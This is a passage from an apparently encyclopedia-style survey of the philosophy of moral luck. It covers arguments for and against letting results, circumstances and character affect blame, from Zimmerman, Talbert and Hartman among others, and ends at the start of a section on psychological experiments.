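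Even if there are facts about what people would do, those facts may not be grounds for blame. Hanna imagines Jenny, who lives in a stable, isolated utopia and never developed some of the traits that would lead her to resist tyranny. She would collaborate under conditions like those of Nazi Germany. On Zimmerman's view, she is as culpable as a real collaborator. Hanna disagrees, because those conditions are too unlikely and too far from Jenny's life. He argues that culpable people have failed to respond to reasons, and that Jenny has no strong reason to worry about how she would behave under the Nazis.

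In Hanna's other case, Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows that he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he takes another route. It seems wrong to call him as culpable as a promise-breaker when he is making an effort to keep his promise. Zimmerman might reply that hypothetical choices count only when people cannot control whether they face them. But then Jimmy would become as culpable as a promise-breaker if the McDonald's closed down, since he would no longer be the one keeping himself away. His blame would depend on luck, which Zimmerman's view was supposed to prevent.

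Someone who considers all the hypothetical lives of Jenny and the collaborator may still judge them equally, as Zimmerman does, and the two sides simply have different intuitions on this point. But Hanna can explain why Georg's escape troubles people more than Jenny's. Georg had set out to kill and luck interfered with his plans, whereas Jenny had no plans to collaborate. If this is right, Georg is considerably culpable because of what he actually intended. A defender of quality of will can say so without relying on Zimmerman's argument, provided he accepts that Jenny and the emigrant are both luckier and less to blame than the collaborators.

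### The coach's last shot

One can also deny luck in results without taking any view about hypothetical lives. David Enoch's *Playing the Hand You're Dealt* (2019), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does this by starting from a nonmoral decision. A basketball coach has to choose who will take the last shot of a tied game. Suppose one player makes 45% of such shots and another 35%. The coach picks the better shooter, who misses. Her choice was rational, and it would have been no more rational if the ball had gone in. We judge her choice by the probabilities available to her.

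Enoch offers this as proof that people can evaluate choices without regard to how they turn out, so we could at least judge a decision to drive with neglected brakes the same way. He argues that we also have reason to do so, because we use moral evaluation to predict how people will behave, and the quality of someone's choices predicts this better than a single result does. For example, a coach who always picks the better shooter will win more games over a season than one who picks badly and gets lucky in one game.

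The appeal to prediction is the weaker part of the argument. There is evidence that people often use past outcomes to predict future conduct, whether or not it is rational to do so. Moral evaluation may also serve other purposes. Results may matter on Mitchell Berman's account of what blame does. If part of the point of blame is to answer victims' complaints, for example, there is a reason for blame to depend on harm. Nelkin thinks the parallel between rational and moral evaluation can stand without the appeal to prediction, and that it is close enough that anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to explain why.

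Williams would have rejected the parallel, since he thought that even the rational justification of a choice like Gauguin's could depend on its success. But the coach will make many similar decisions, like the investor whom Williams contrasted with Gauguin, and careless driving resembles coaching in this respect. An opponent could more plausibly object that a missed shot gives nobody a complaint against the coach, whereas the child's parents have one against the driver. The two sides disagree about whether the death adds to the parents' complaint or only shows them that they have one, and the basketball example doesn't settle this.

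Enoch's parallel also leaves some luck in place. The coach did not choose all the facts that shaped her decision, and a good judge of her choice takes those facts as given. If moral assessment works the same way, it ignores luck in how a choice turns out, but not luck in the circumstances the agent faced when choosing. The argument therefore does not support Zimmerman's claims about people who faced different choices.

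### Who caused the death

Talbert (2024) argues in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* that people who act from malice are no more to blame when they cause an injury than when they don't. To be blameworthy, he says, is to be a fitting target of resentment and similar attitudes, and resentment is a fitting response to a moral affront, which is roughly a failure to show others the regard they are due. If someone injures a neighbour out of malice, the neighbour has reason to regret the injury and to resent the affront. The injury is not itself an affront. Nor is causing it, because people sometimes knowingly cause injuries for reasons we accept, and then we have no ground for offence. Malice is offensive whether or not it leads to an injury, and Talbert concludes that an injury does not make it more offensive.

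Talbert tests this claim on cases that Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio devised to study how responsibility depends on causation. In one of Bernstein's cases, two assassins shoot a victim, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In another, the victim is hardier and dies only because both bullets hit him. Bernstein proposes that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much they contributed to causing it. On that view, we need a theory of causation to compare the assassins' responsibility.

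Philosophers disagree about which theory of causation is right. Some think that a cause produces its effect by transferring energy to it. On this view, each assassin of the ordinary victim supplied enough energy to kill him, while each assassin of the hardy victim supplied only part of the energy needed, so the ordinary victim's killers are more responsible. Others think that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The ordinary victim would have died even if one of his killers had stayed at home, but the hardy victim would have lived if either of his killers had, so on this view the hardy victim's killers are more responsible.

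Suppose a philosopher switches from the theory about what would have happened without the cause to the theory about energy. If blame followed causal contribution, she would have to change her mind about which assassins deserve more blame. Talbert finds this implausible, because the philosopher has learned nothing new about the assassins' attitudes to killing or about how those attitudes shaped their decisions. If she knew all that and was unsure only about causation, it would be strange if she had to settle the metaphysics before deciding whether to resent them.

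Talbert argues that an assassin is no less to blame when others join in, because the assassin's contempt for the victim is no milder. He allows that the number of people involved may affect responsibility for the outcome. Bernstein and Sartorio both accept that a person's responsibility can depend on this number, but they disagree about when. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that is enough by itself to kill the victim, and expects readers to agree that the crowd reduces each one's responsibility. Sartorio thinks that if any one button were enough, she would be as responsible as if she had acted alone. She thinks her responsibility would be lower if she were one of three people who must all press their buttons to cause an explosion, and lower still if there were a thousand.

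According to an argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome can affect how blameworthy someone is only because that person caused it, so if causal contribution is irrelevant to blame, outcomes are too. A defender of luck in results might accept that the size of the contribution makes no difference but still hold that causing a death at all does. It may also be a mistake to divide responsibility for a death among a hundred killers, since each of them could be fully responsible for it.

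To rule this out, Talbert needs cases in which it is uncertain whether the agent caused the harm in the relevant way. In one, which Sartorio adapts, a man sees a child drowning and could easily try to save him, but decides not to. He does not know that sharks in the water would have stopped him. He is not responsible for the death, because he could not have prevented it, but Talbert thinks that learning about the sharks should not improve our view of his decision. In a case of Bernstein's, an assassin shoots at a victim and misses, but the shot wakes a cassowary, a large and dangerous bird, which mauls the victim to death. Bernstein thinks the death came about too strangely for the assassin to be fully culpable for it. Talbert asks us to suppose that the assassin had planned all along to use the bird. The assassin may now be responsible for a killing, but we have not learned that he had any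 more contempt for his victim than we thought. These verdicts are plausible, but they will persuade only readers who did not already think that a killing matters in itself.

The reply that Talbert takes most seriously comes from Lang's *Strokes of Luck* (2021). Dylan and Akira both want to harm strangers, and each presses one of two buttons at random, knowing that either will injure somebody. Dylan's button kills ten people and Akira's breaks one person's arm. According to Lang, the results determine how bad the intentions were, so Dylan's intention was worse than Akira's and he is more to blame. If so, even a theory that assesses only the will must take results into account. Talbert agrees that it is more regrettable that Dylan had his intention than that Akira had hers. But the ten deaths do not show that Dylan had less regard for other people than Akira did, and Talbert thinks people deserve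 resentment for lacking that regard.

Talbert can accept the common claim that someone is to blame *for* a death, but only in a weak sense, in which the death results from motives that already make the person blameworthy. He rejects the strong sense, in which the death adds to the blame. In an example he adapts from Bernstein, an officer named Jane has one bullet left and fails to save any of her soldiers, and one soldier's parent blames her for the death. If Jane did not care about her soldiers, she deserves the parent's blame, but for not caring. If the parent then learned that the soldier had survived, the anger would probably fade, and Jane would get less blame than she deserves.

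Talbert's argument depends on the premise that only disregard makes resentment fitting. He admits that people blame those who cause harm more than his theory would justify, and he suggests that the people doing the blaming mistakenly attribute disregard to those they blame. Anyone who thinks that culpably causing a death can itself make resentment fitting will take the same behaviour as evidence against the premise. His argument makes it harder to hold that blame varies with the amount of harm a person caused, and defenders of resultant luck need to explain why a result should make conduct more offensive.

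### Responsibility for nothing outside the will

Talbert allows that people can be responsible for outcomes, provided this does not make them more to blame, but Khoury denies that they can. In a 2018 paper that Talbert discusses, Khoury argues that people can be blameworthy only for what makes them blameworthy, which is always their willings, the exertions of will behind their actions. On this view, a murderer is responsible for his willing but not for the death that followed, so his responsibility has the same scope as that of a would-be murderer who missed. Zimmerman includes the death in the scope of the murderer's responsibility but denies that it affects the degree.

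Khoury argues that a driver who is not responsible for a death may still have a reason to act, because causing harm may itself create a duty to compensate the victim. The duty can fall on Williams's faultless lorry driver, so it does not depend on blame. Talbert agrees about compensation. He once thought that causing harm could also create duties to apologize, but he gave this up when referees for his paper pointed out that a change in our views about causation should not change how much anyone owes in apology.

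The more serious objection is Nagel's point that people do not fully control what they will either. If lack of control rules out blaming people for a death, it seems to rule out blaming them for their will too. Hartman argues that no principled line separates luck in results from the other kinds. Khoury acknowledges in his handbook chapter that both those who accept all moral luck and those who deny all of it consider the line arbitrary.

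Khoury answers by questioning whether the debate should be about control. He imagines two students, Manny and Ari, who believe that luck cannot affect moral responsibility and are disturbed to find that they judge a drunk driver who kills someone more harshly than one who does not. Manny explains his belief by the Control Principle. Ari instead thinks that the two drivers are equally to blame because they were equally negligent, and that whatever lies outside a person's character is a matter of luck. When his professor points out that character is also a matter of luck, Ari is not much troubled, because he knows that people do not fully control their characters and control was never his concern.

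According to Khoury, a good account of the problem should count Ari as having it, and so should understand luck as contingency rather than as a lack of control. People often use "luck" to draw a contrast, as when they say that success is a matter of luck and not hard work. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on willings can similarly say that results are a matter of luck relative to the will. The line between will and results then comes from a theory of responsibility, and is no more arbitrary than that theory. But the theory's defenders can no longer rely on the Control Principle, which many people find obvious, and must show on other grounds that the will is what matters.

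A view that bases blame on something inner must also choose between the will and character. Rescher and Thomson held that people are fundamentally responsible for aspects of their character. Suppose, as in Thomson's example, that two judges are equally corrupt but only one is offered a bribe, which he accepts. On a theory of character, they are equally to blame. On a theory of willings, the judge who accepted the bribe can be more to blame, because he has willed something the other has not. The case of the careless drivers made it seem obvious that blame depends on something inner, but both theories imply the same verdict about it, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

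*Drawing a Line* (Demirtas 2025) defends the most popular position, which rejects moral luck in results but accepts that other kinds are possible. Demirtas argues that circumstances and character can affect what makes a person responsible, but the results of an action cannot. A man's upbringing may make him cruel, and his cruelty may make him responsible, but whatever makes him responsible is already in place before his bullet hits or misses. This gives a reason to treat results differently, though a defender of resultant luck will not accept that everything relevant is in place before the bullet arrives.

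### Equal prospects

Many people object to letting luck affect blame because they think moral luck is unfair. Zimmerman once wrote that it would be unfair to blame a collaborator more than someone who was never in a position to collaborate, because neither controlled the difference in their circumstances. Hartman, following Hanna, replies that it would be unfair only if we applied different standards to the two or judged them on something irrelevant. We apply one standard if we judge both by what they actually did, and whether their circumstances are relevant is the point in dispute.

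Philip Swenson thinks that moral luck is unfair, but that the unfairness can be removed without blaming everyone equally. In *Moral Luck, Free Will Theodicies, and Theological Determinism*, he compares three men who are each offered $10,000 to commit a murder. Abe shoots and kills his victim. Ben would very likely have shot, but a truck gets in the way before he decides. Chase is naturally virtuous and decides not to shoot. It seems clear to Swenson that Abe is the most to blame, but this also seems unfair to him, since Abe did not choose his character or the absence of a truck.

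Swenson's solution is that everyone has an expected desert of 0 before making a free choice. An action earns positive desert if it deserves praise and negative desert if it deserves blame, and expected desert is the average a person would earn by facing the same situation many times. Suppose that Abe is 50% likely to kill, and that he would earn +25 for resisting a strong temptation and −25 for giving in. His expected desert is 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 25 = 0. Chase is 90% likely to refrain. Because refraining is easier for him, he would earn only +10 for it but −90 for killing, and his expected desert is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. Ben makes no morally significant choice and stays at 0. So none of them had worse prospects than the others until Abe decided to kill.

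The idea develops Roger Crisp's suggestion that a harder choice can be more praiseworthy and that failing at it is a lesser wrong. It fits the common view that we should expect more from people who have had advantages. However, requiring expected desert to be 0 fixes only the ratio of credit to blame, not their size. Suppose a man with a terrible upbringing is 90% likely to kill, and he deserves −90 if he does. For his expected desert to be 0, he must deserve +810 for refraining, since 0.1 × 810 = 0.9 × 90. If +810 seems too much credit for not committing a murder, we have to reduce his blame. If he gets +90 for refraining, he gets only −10 for killing, a ninth of what Chase would get. Some readers will welcome this leniency, and others will think it lets hardened killers off too lightly.

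Swenson accepts that on his view nobody can have a chance of earning praise without some risk of earning blame, because that would put their expected desert above 0. He also thinks the solution fails if determinism is true. If earlier events, or God, had settled that Abe would kill, Abe could say he never had an even chance. A philosopher might still assign him a probability of 50% based on his psychology and surroundings, but Swenson thinks the sense of unfairness would return. So anyone who believes people can be responsible for choices that earlier events determined cannot use equal prospects to remove the unfairness.

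Nelkin doubts that Swenson's view removes luck, even when nothing determines the agent's choice. In an earlier paper, Swenson imagined two walkers, Alice, who comes across a drowning child and rescues him, and Claire, who meets nobody. He gave Alice the same figures as Chase, so that she and Claire had equal prospects, and he held that only Alice's free choice made their desert differ. Nelkin points out that people are sometimes to blame for things they unwittingly fail to do, even though they exercised no agency. If Alice had carelessly failed to notice the child, she could have a negative score although she made no choice. Claire would still be at 0, and the difference between them would be due to the child's presence, which neither of them controlled. This violates the corollary of the Control Principle, and Nelkin thinks Swenson's view is better described as a view against unfairness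 than as one against luck. Swenson allows that this may be a matter of terminology.

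## Arguments that outcomes and circumstances count

Anyone who accepts moral luck has to drop or restrict the Control Principle and explain why so many people find it obvious. Some philosophers treat the reactions that conflict with the principle as evidence against it. Others look for a weaker principle that people could easily mistake for it. Robert Hartman tries to show that people who already accept luck in circumstances have reason to accept luck in results.

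### Guilt as evidence

The legal philosopher Michael Moore points out that people resent someone who causes harm more than someone who takes the same risk and harms nobody, and that they feel guiltier when their own risk-taking causes harm. When deciding what to do, they also feel that the consequences affect the moral quality of the choice. Moore thinks the best explanation of these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more to blame.

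Wolf could say that the driver who killed a child feels guilt about neglecting the brakes, as a careless driver who got home safely would, and agent-regret about the death, as Williams's faultless lorry driver does, and that the mixture seems like extra guilt. Moore doubts that people confuse the two so easily. If Moore is right, the driver also feels guilty about the death itself.

Gardner (2012), in *Wrongdoing by Results*, agrees with Moore that results matter morally but finds his argument from guilt circular. Moore argues that we are guiltier when we cause harm because we feel guiltier. To get from the feeling to the fact, he needs another premise, and the obvious one is that the extra guilt we feel is appropriate. But it is appropriate only if we are guiltier, so Moore would be assuming what he set out to prove. Gardner adds that Moore would not accept the same argument if it started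 from our beliefs instead of our feelings, since Moore thinks people can be systematically wrong about morality.

Moore holds that emotions, like judgments, sometimes respond to real moral features of the world. Gardner sees no reason to trust emotions more than beliefs, since reflection can correct a belief without changing the feeling that went with it. He grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s and says he might still feel uneasy on seeing two men embrace in the street, although he believes there is nothing wrong with it.

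The charge of circularity matters less if Moore offers his conclusion only as the best explanation of the feelings. He must then show that it explains them better than alternatives such as the epistemic argument, which is weakest when people judge themselves. Guilt is therefore Moore's best evidence, though it can be mistaken even if most people feel it.

Gardner's preferred argument develops a remark by the legal scholar Tony Honoré. If we have no moral reason to bring about a result, we have no moral reason to try to bring it about. People who refuse to assess actions by their results should therefore refuse to assess them by their intentions, which leaves nothing about the agent to assess. An opponent can accept that results make trying worthwhile and still assess only the trying. Enoch's basketball coach has good reason to want the ball to go in, but we judge her choice of shooter by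 the odds of scoring.

### What control requires

Moore also argues that morality is immune to luck only if "luck" means freakishness, and that people mistake this idea for the less plausible Control Principle. In moral contexts, people who talk about luck usually mean that what happened was far from normal, not that the agent lacked control. Moore imagines two men who fire at their victims in the same way from the same distance. One bullet hits, and an unexpected and unusually strong wind deflects the other. In Nagel's sense both men are subject to luck, since neither controls the wind. In the ordinary sense, Moore says, the man who hit his target was not lucky. He was also in control of what he did, even though he could not have stopped a hurricane.

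This would explain why Bernstein hesitates to hold the assassin fully culpable when his stray shot wakes the cassowary. But in Moore's example, a freak wind thwarted one of the men. If he is less to blame than the man who hit, a freak event has affected blame after all. Nelkin adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a defender of the Control Principle can accept Moore's idea as a further condition on blame without giving up the principle.

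Many philosophers of free will respond to causal luck in a similar way. Compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if earlier events determine their actions, distinguish causes that take away a person's capacity to respond to reasons from causes that leave it intact. A driver may control neither the seizure that makes him swerve nor the upbringing that made him impatient, but only the seizure stops him from acting on good reasons to drive carefully. Robert Kane, who denies that earlier events determine free choices, holds that a choice is not a fluke if the person's own efforts and intentions caused it. Both accounts require less control than the Control Principle does, since people may not control the sources of their capacities and intentions.

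### Risks that people could have declined

Michael Otsuka replaces the Control Principle with the claim that people are blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid blame altogether. If they had that control, the harm they cause can make them more blameworthy, even if they could not control whether it happened.

Otsuka borrows a distinction from Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. Option luck is how a risk turns out when the person should have anticipated it and could have declined it. Brute luck is how other risks turn out. Someone who loses a fortune at a casino has bad option luck, and someone who loses a house in an earthquake has bad brute luck. If a dog darts in front of a careful driver and is killed, its death is bad brute luck and she is not to blame. A reckless driver who kills a dog is to blame, and may be more to blame than an equally reckless driver who gets home without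 hitting anything. Otsuka thinks the dead dog's owner could reasonably feel more resentment than an owner whose dog escaped, and he takes this as support for blaming the driver who killed the dog more.

Otsuka (2009), in *Moral luck: Optional, not brute*, argues that fairness does not rule out moral luck when it is option luck. The reckless driver could have escaped all blame by slowing down, so she has less reason to complain that luck made things worse. The same is true of the driver who neglected his brakes, because he should have anticipated the risk even if he never decided to gamble.

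Nelkin replies that the reckless driver may be responsible for more things without being more to blame. Dworkin's distinction concerns which losses people should bear, so it may fit the scope of responsibility better than the degree of blame. If two friends place the same bet and only one loses, the loser has to pay, but his bet was no more foolish than his friend's. A critic can also say that the owner's extra resentment is understandable but not justified, or deny that the degree of blame matches the degree of reasonable resentment.

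Otsuka's condition would not excuse the camp officer, who could have refused to serve, but it would excuse Nagel's envious woman if she could do nothing about her envy.

### Attitudes that nobody chose

Adams argues in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that people can deserve blame for involuntary attitudes such as unjust anger, jealousy, contempt and ingratitude. He counts something as voluntary if a person would do it right away when, and only when, she fully tried or chose to. In this sense, people can voluntarily sit or stand, but they cannot voluntarily stop being angry.

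Adams thinks people can be at fault for their anger itself, not only for what they do out of it. He imagines being furious with someone without good cause, but never shouting at them or speaking ill of them. His restraint is to his credit, but the anger is still a fault, and it may keep him from thinking fairly about the other person. Self-righteousness is a harder case. Two friends may wrong each other about equally even though one of them behaves almost impeccably, because he cares more about being in the right than about the friendship. If he pretends to be humble, he is insincere, and if he doesn't, he is openly self-righteous. Adams thinks he is clearly to blame, even though he could not avoid giving offence by choosing differently.

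Another suggestion is that people are to blame for letting such attitudes develop. Adams asks you to imagine discovering that you resent someone who made great sacrifices for you. You may have treated her badly, but you did so because you were already ungrateful. You didn't fight the ingratitude, but you didn't know about it, and nobody blames a householder for ignoring termites he had no reason to suspect. If you should have known, it is probably because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about the truth, which is another fault you never chose. If we look for an earlier choice, we keep finding involuntary faults. Even where there was such a choice, it may have been a minor one. Someone who failed to leave a bad situation in time may end up bitter and racist, and the racism is worse than the failure to leave.

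Many people object that blaming someone for an involuntary attitude is unfair to those who had a bad upbringing and struggle bravely against its effects. Adams agrees that they deserve credit for the struggle, as well as blame for the attitude. He adds that the credit also depends on something involuntary, their motive. A man who tries to rid himself of contempt for others deserves no credit if he is only curious whether he can. The philosopher Alan Donagan suggested that an officer who grew up in the Hitler Youth might not be culpable for failing to understand his duties to civilians. Adams disagrees, because the officer's evil beliefs are part of who he is morally, however he came by them. He thinks the officer's education gives him a claim to mercy but does not exempt him from blame.

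Adams limits such blame by holding that people are directly responsible only for states of mind that respond to information rich enough to allow a fairly adequate ethical appreciation of what those states are about. This presumably excludes a baby's rage. Like the Control Principle, this limit requires that what people are responsible for come from them in the right way, but something can come from them in that way without being under their control.

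Critics reply that one can think badly of a trait without blaming its owner. Gary Watson distinguishes judgments of virtue and vice, which philosophers call aretaic, from judgments that hold people accountable. We could call the officer vicious but blame him only for what he does and for failing to do anything about his beliefs. This covers much of what Adams describes, since calling someone self-righteous is already a serious criticism, but it leaves out reproach. Adams thinks that an ungrateful person who repents sees her ingratitude as an opposition of her own, unlike a toothache, and that saying she cannot help it gives her an excuse to go on being ungrateful. But that mainly shows that it is useful to take responsibility for one's attitudes, and Wolf's nameless virtue involves doing so even for things one was not to blame for.

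If Strawson is right that resentment responds to ill will, Adams's view is easier to accept. People usually resent contempt without first asking whether the other person chose to feel it.

### Three assassins

Moore argues that if luck is morally irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere, because luck is luck. He concludes that anyone who lets luck in circumstances or character affect blame must let luck in results affect it too. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, accepts this conclusion but thinks that Moore's reason for it only restates the point in dispute.

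Hartman argues by analogy instead, and addresses philosophers who accept luck in circumstances but reject luck in results. He describes three assassins who make the same plans. Sneezy has an allergic fit when the time comes and cannot pull the trigger, though otherwise she would have. Off-Target fires, but a bird catches the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills her target. Hartman calls his reasoning the Parallelism Argument:

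1. Sneezy differs from Off-Target in much the same way as Off-Target differs from Bullseye. Luck separates the members of each pair, although Sneezy would freely have done what Off-Target did, and Off-Target freely did what Bullseye did. All three have very similar states of mind. Off-Target's shot and Bullseye's killing both depend on the voluntary choice of the person responsible.
2. Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy, partly because of luck.
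3. So there is good evidence that Bullseye is more to blame than Off-Target, partly because of luck.

Hartman can take the second premise from his opponents, but he also gives some support for it. He imagines Charles, who enjoys gambling but has never been reckless. If Charles lost his job, he would gamble away his savings. His wife, Jan, learns this from an angel and blames him, although he still has the job. When we blame people, we normally protest against what they did and invite remorse. Charles would find Jan's blame bewildering, because he thinks such gambling is repugnant and has no plans to do it. Hartman takes this as evidence against Zimmerman's view that people are as much to blame for what they would have done as for what they did. We learn less from the case about Sneezy, who planned a murder and went to commit it, because we can blame her for what she actually did.

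Nelkin says that people who accept luck in circumstances need not think it always affects blame, so they can hold that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally to blame. The camp officer does seem more to blame than the man in Argentina. But if Hartman used that pair for his second premise, his analogy would be weaker, because the two men differ in far more ways than Off-Target and Bullseye do. Nyman argues that the analogy is too weak even with Sneezy.

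One can also accept that Off-Target is more to blame than Sneezy on the grounds that only Off-Target fired. Bullseye did nothing more than Off-Target did, so if the degree of blame depends only on free actions, the bird cannot affect how much either is to blame. Hartman objects that this condition assumes what his opponents need to prove, and he asks for an independent reason to believe it. Demirtas's argument that results come too late to make anyone responsible is one such reason, and the analogy alone does not refute that argument.

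Rivera-López thinks we should accept moral luck where we could not hold people responsible without it. Everyone's choices depend on circumstances, so we could blame nobody if we refused to accept luck in circumstances, but we could still blame people for their attempts if we refused to accept luck in results. Hartman answers that Rivera-López needs the stronger claim that we should accept moral luck *only* where we could not hold people responsible without it, and that this claim needs its own defence.

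*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* rejects Rivera-López's argument but defends the same combination of views. When results depend on luck, people judge the very thing that was a matter of luck, such as a death, but when circumstances depend on luck, they judge something else. The corrupt judge was unlucky that somebody offered him a bribe, but we condemn him for taking it, which was under his control. The paper's real-life example is Oskar Stöhr and Jack Yufe, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 whose parents soon separated. Stöhr's mother took him to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and joined the Hitler Youth. Yufe stayed with his father, grew up Jewish and later served in the Israeli navy. If luck decided which twin went to Germany, it decided where they grew up, but people judge the men they became.

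This gives a reason to stop at circumstances. However, if a trait is essential to a person, the trait is both a matter of luck and the thing people judge, just as a result is. Someone who rejected luck in results for this reason would therefore also have to give up blaming people for such traits.

If luck in results affects blame, Hartman must explain why so many people think the two drivers are equally to blame. He adapts an answer from John Greco, who distinguishes a person's moral record from their moral worth. The record covers the actual traits, actions and consequences for which someone deserves praise or blame. Worth is how good or bad a person is, and it also depends on what they would freely do in other situations. A driver who kills a child is no worse a person than an equally reckless driver who does not, and Hartman thinks people wrongly infer from this that she is no more to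 blame. Zimmerman could say that people who blame her more make the opposite mistake, confusing being responsible for more things with being more to blame. Hartman concedes that such explanations have little force without independent reasons to think the intuition is wrong.

### Fairness and five drivers

Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, uses five characters to test the common complaint that moral luck is unfair. Killer drives home drunk from a party, swerves onto the kerb and kills a pedestrian. Merely Reckless also drives home drunk and swerves onto the kerb, but nobody is there. No Start gets into her car drunk but cannot start it. Works Tonight would have driven home drunk if her employer had not called her in. Scarred Childhood lost her father to a drunk driver and developed a subconscious policy of never driving drunk. Without that experience, she would have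 driven drunk.

If fairness means that luck cannot affect blame, the five must be equally to blame. But fairness in this sense would also require everybody to have the same opportunities to deserve praise and avoid blame. Hartman thinks a person could have these only by creating herself from nothing, which is impossible, so nobody would be responsible for anything. If fairness does not demand this much, people's circumstances and characters can affect how much they are to blame. Hartman thinks it is just as fair to let results affect blame. He concludes that philosophers who accept some kinds of moral luck and reject others cannot appeal to fairness to justify the distinction.

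This argument does not affect those who reject luck in results on grounds other than fairness, such as Talbert, who argues that only disregard makes resentment fitting. A philosopher who objects on grounds of fairness could reply that holding anyone responsible unavoidably involves some unfairness, but that we should not add more than necessary. That reply depends on the claim Hartman challenged Rivera-López to defend.

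It is also hard to say where the line between luck in circumstances and luck in results falls. If actions are bodily movements, No Start did not do what Merely Reckless did, and the difference between them is luck in circumstances. If actions are purely mental events, the two women did the same thing, and the failed engine is luck in results.

### Luck that comes back to the same people

Each of these stories involves a single stroke of luck. Bruce Waller argues that an early advantage is more likely to grow than to disappear, against the view that luck evens out. Hartman reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett as holding that view about luck in character.

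Radoilska (2020), in *Circumstance, Answerability and Luck*, describes a form of luck that does not even out, which she calls deep circumstantial luck. Her main example is a pair of news reports after a natural disaster, each with a photograph of a man walking through chest-deep water with food from a shop. One caption describes a light-skinned man as a local resident who has found food, and the other describes a dark-skinned man as a young man who has looted it. Neither man chose his description, and people who share the second man's skin colour can expect similar descriptions in many other situations. Radoilska thinks that people react to such a man with distrust more than with blame. His position is insecure even when nobody accuses him of anything, because he knows that somebody could have, and this makes any initiative risky for him, even a good one.

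Hartman suggests that luck in circumstances partly corrects itself, because people who face harder tests deserve more praise for passing and less blame for failing. In Radoilska's cases, the person facing the harder test gets more blame. Taking food from a flooded shop is riskier for one man than for another, and people also judge the man at greater risk more harshly for it.

On the definition of moral luck that Nelkin uses, however, the judgment has to be correct. If the two men did the same thing in the same need, the caption that calls one of them a looter is wrong, and a well-informed observer would judge them alike. The example therefore shows that luck can affect who is judged fairly, and that the same people may be judged unfairly again and again, but not that luck changes what people deserve. A defender of moral luck could use the case more directly by looking at how such treatment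 affects people over time, since someone who has learned that offering help brings suspicion may stop offering it.

### What blame is for

Margaret Urban Walker thinks we should not want a world governed by the Control Principle. She argues that the principle suits only "pure" agents, who are responsible only for what they control. People need to be able to depend on each other, and a friend's need for help is rarely under anybody's control. Walker says our "responsibilities outrun control", and that we could not rely on pure agents to care for people or clean up after disasters.

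Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that trying is not enough to fulfill some ordinary duties. Parents are responsible for seeing that their children are fed, and a ship's captain is responsible for getting everyone safely to port.

Nelkin doubts that a world without moral luck would be so bleak. People who deny that results affect blame can still hold that everyone must reduce the risk of doing harm, and people who deny that circumstances affect blame can still tell everyone to develop qualities that will help in whatever situations arise. One could also accept everything Adams says about the captain's job without blaming a captain who did everything possible and lost the ship in a storm, because being in charge of an outcome doesn't by itself put someone at fault when it goes wrong.

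Other philosophers ask what blaming achieves. Jensen gives practical reasons for being harsher with the driver who kills, without accepting moral luck. Mitchell Berman goes further and treats being blameworthy as being liable to blame, so if the purposes of blame make results relevant, results can affect how blameworthy someone is. The two differ over whether there is a fact about what someone deserves that comes before the practice of blaming. Brynmor Browne accepts luck in results but would change the practice. He thinks we should feel more anger at a successful murderer than at an unsuccessful one, but without hostility or the desire to punish.

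Brian Tomasik, who wants moral judgments to reduce suffering, asks when judging people by results improves what they do. *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik 2013) compares praise and criticism to the signals in reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards. In his example, Mariko, a girl from a fishing family, can let a fish suffocate, which counts as 0, or try to kill it quickly. A quick kill counts as +1, but 1% of the time she misses the brain and makes things worse, which counts as −1. Trying to kill the fish quickly is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98 on average. If we praise or criticize her for each result, she will learn over many fish that quick killing is better, and nobody will need to ask about her intentions.

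How well this works depends on how much weight each result gets. A simple learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (result − old estimate)

Suppose Mariko's estimate is 0.98 when she misses. At a learning rate of 0.1, it falls to 0.98 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.98), or about 0.78, and she carries on. At a learning rate of 0.5, it falls to −0.01, which is below 0, so she goes back to letting the fish suffocate. If she always does whatever seems best, she will then never collect the evidence she needs to correct her estimate.

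Results are a bad guide when we already know the odds. Tomasik imagines a coin that sends one extra chicken to a factory farm on heads and spares two on tails. Each toss spares half a chicken on average, so a person is right to keep tossing even after a run of heads. Results are also a bad guide when learning by trial and error is too dangerous. Tomasik cites Noam Chomsky's view that those who led the world into the Cuban Missile Crisis should not escape blame just because no nuclear war followed. We would need many such crises to learn from results how dangerous they are.

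Tomasik finds a similar trade-off in staff reviews. Suppose a project will produce between $100,000 and $300,000, and the employer pays the worker half. This encourages the worker to care about the right things, but many people would prefer a certain $90,000 to a payment equally likely to fall anywhere between $50,000 and $150,000, even though that payment averages $100,000. People criticized for bad luck may also give up, especially if they see others succeed after worse decisions. But when people are judged by their intentions, they can adjust their beliefs until whatever they want to do seems to have the best prospects. Tomasik therefore recommends a mix, with more weight on results for small actions that people repeat often, and more on the quality of the decision when the stakes are high or the odds are well known.

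## Experiments on how people judge lucky and unlucky agents

In the dispute over results, Moore thinks people who cause harm feel guiltier because they are guiltier, while Talbert thinks those who blame them more mistakenly infer that the agent showed disregard. Psychologists have tested claims like these for decades, mostly by having people read short stories and rate the agent on a scale.

### Two biases and two designs

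Hindsight bias is seeing an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery connect it with Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 description of a "creeping determinism" in how people judge probabilities after the event. Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew when making it. In *Moral luck in investment contexts* (2023), Max and Uhl credit Jonathan Baron and John Hershey with first describing it, in 1988.

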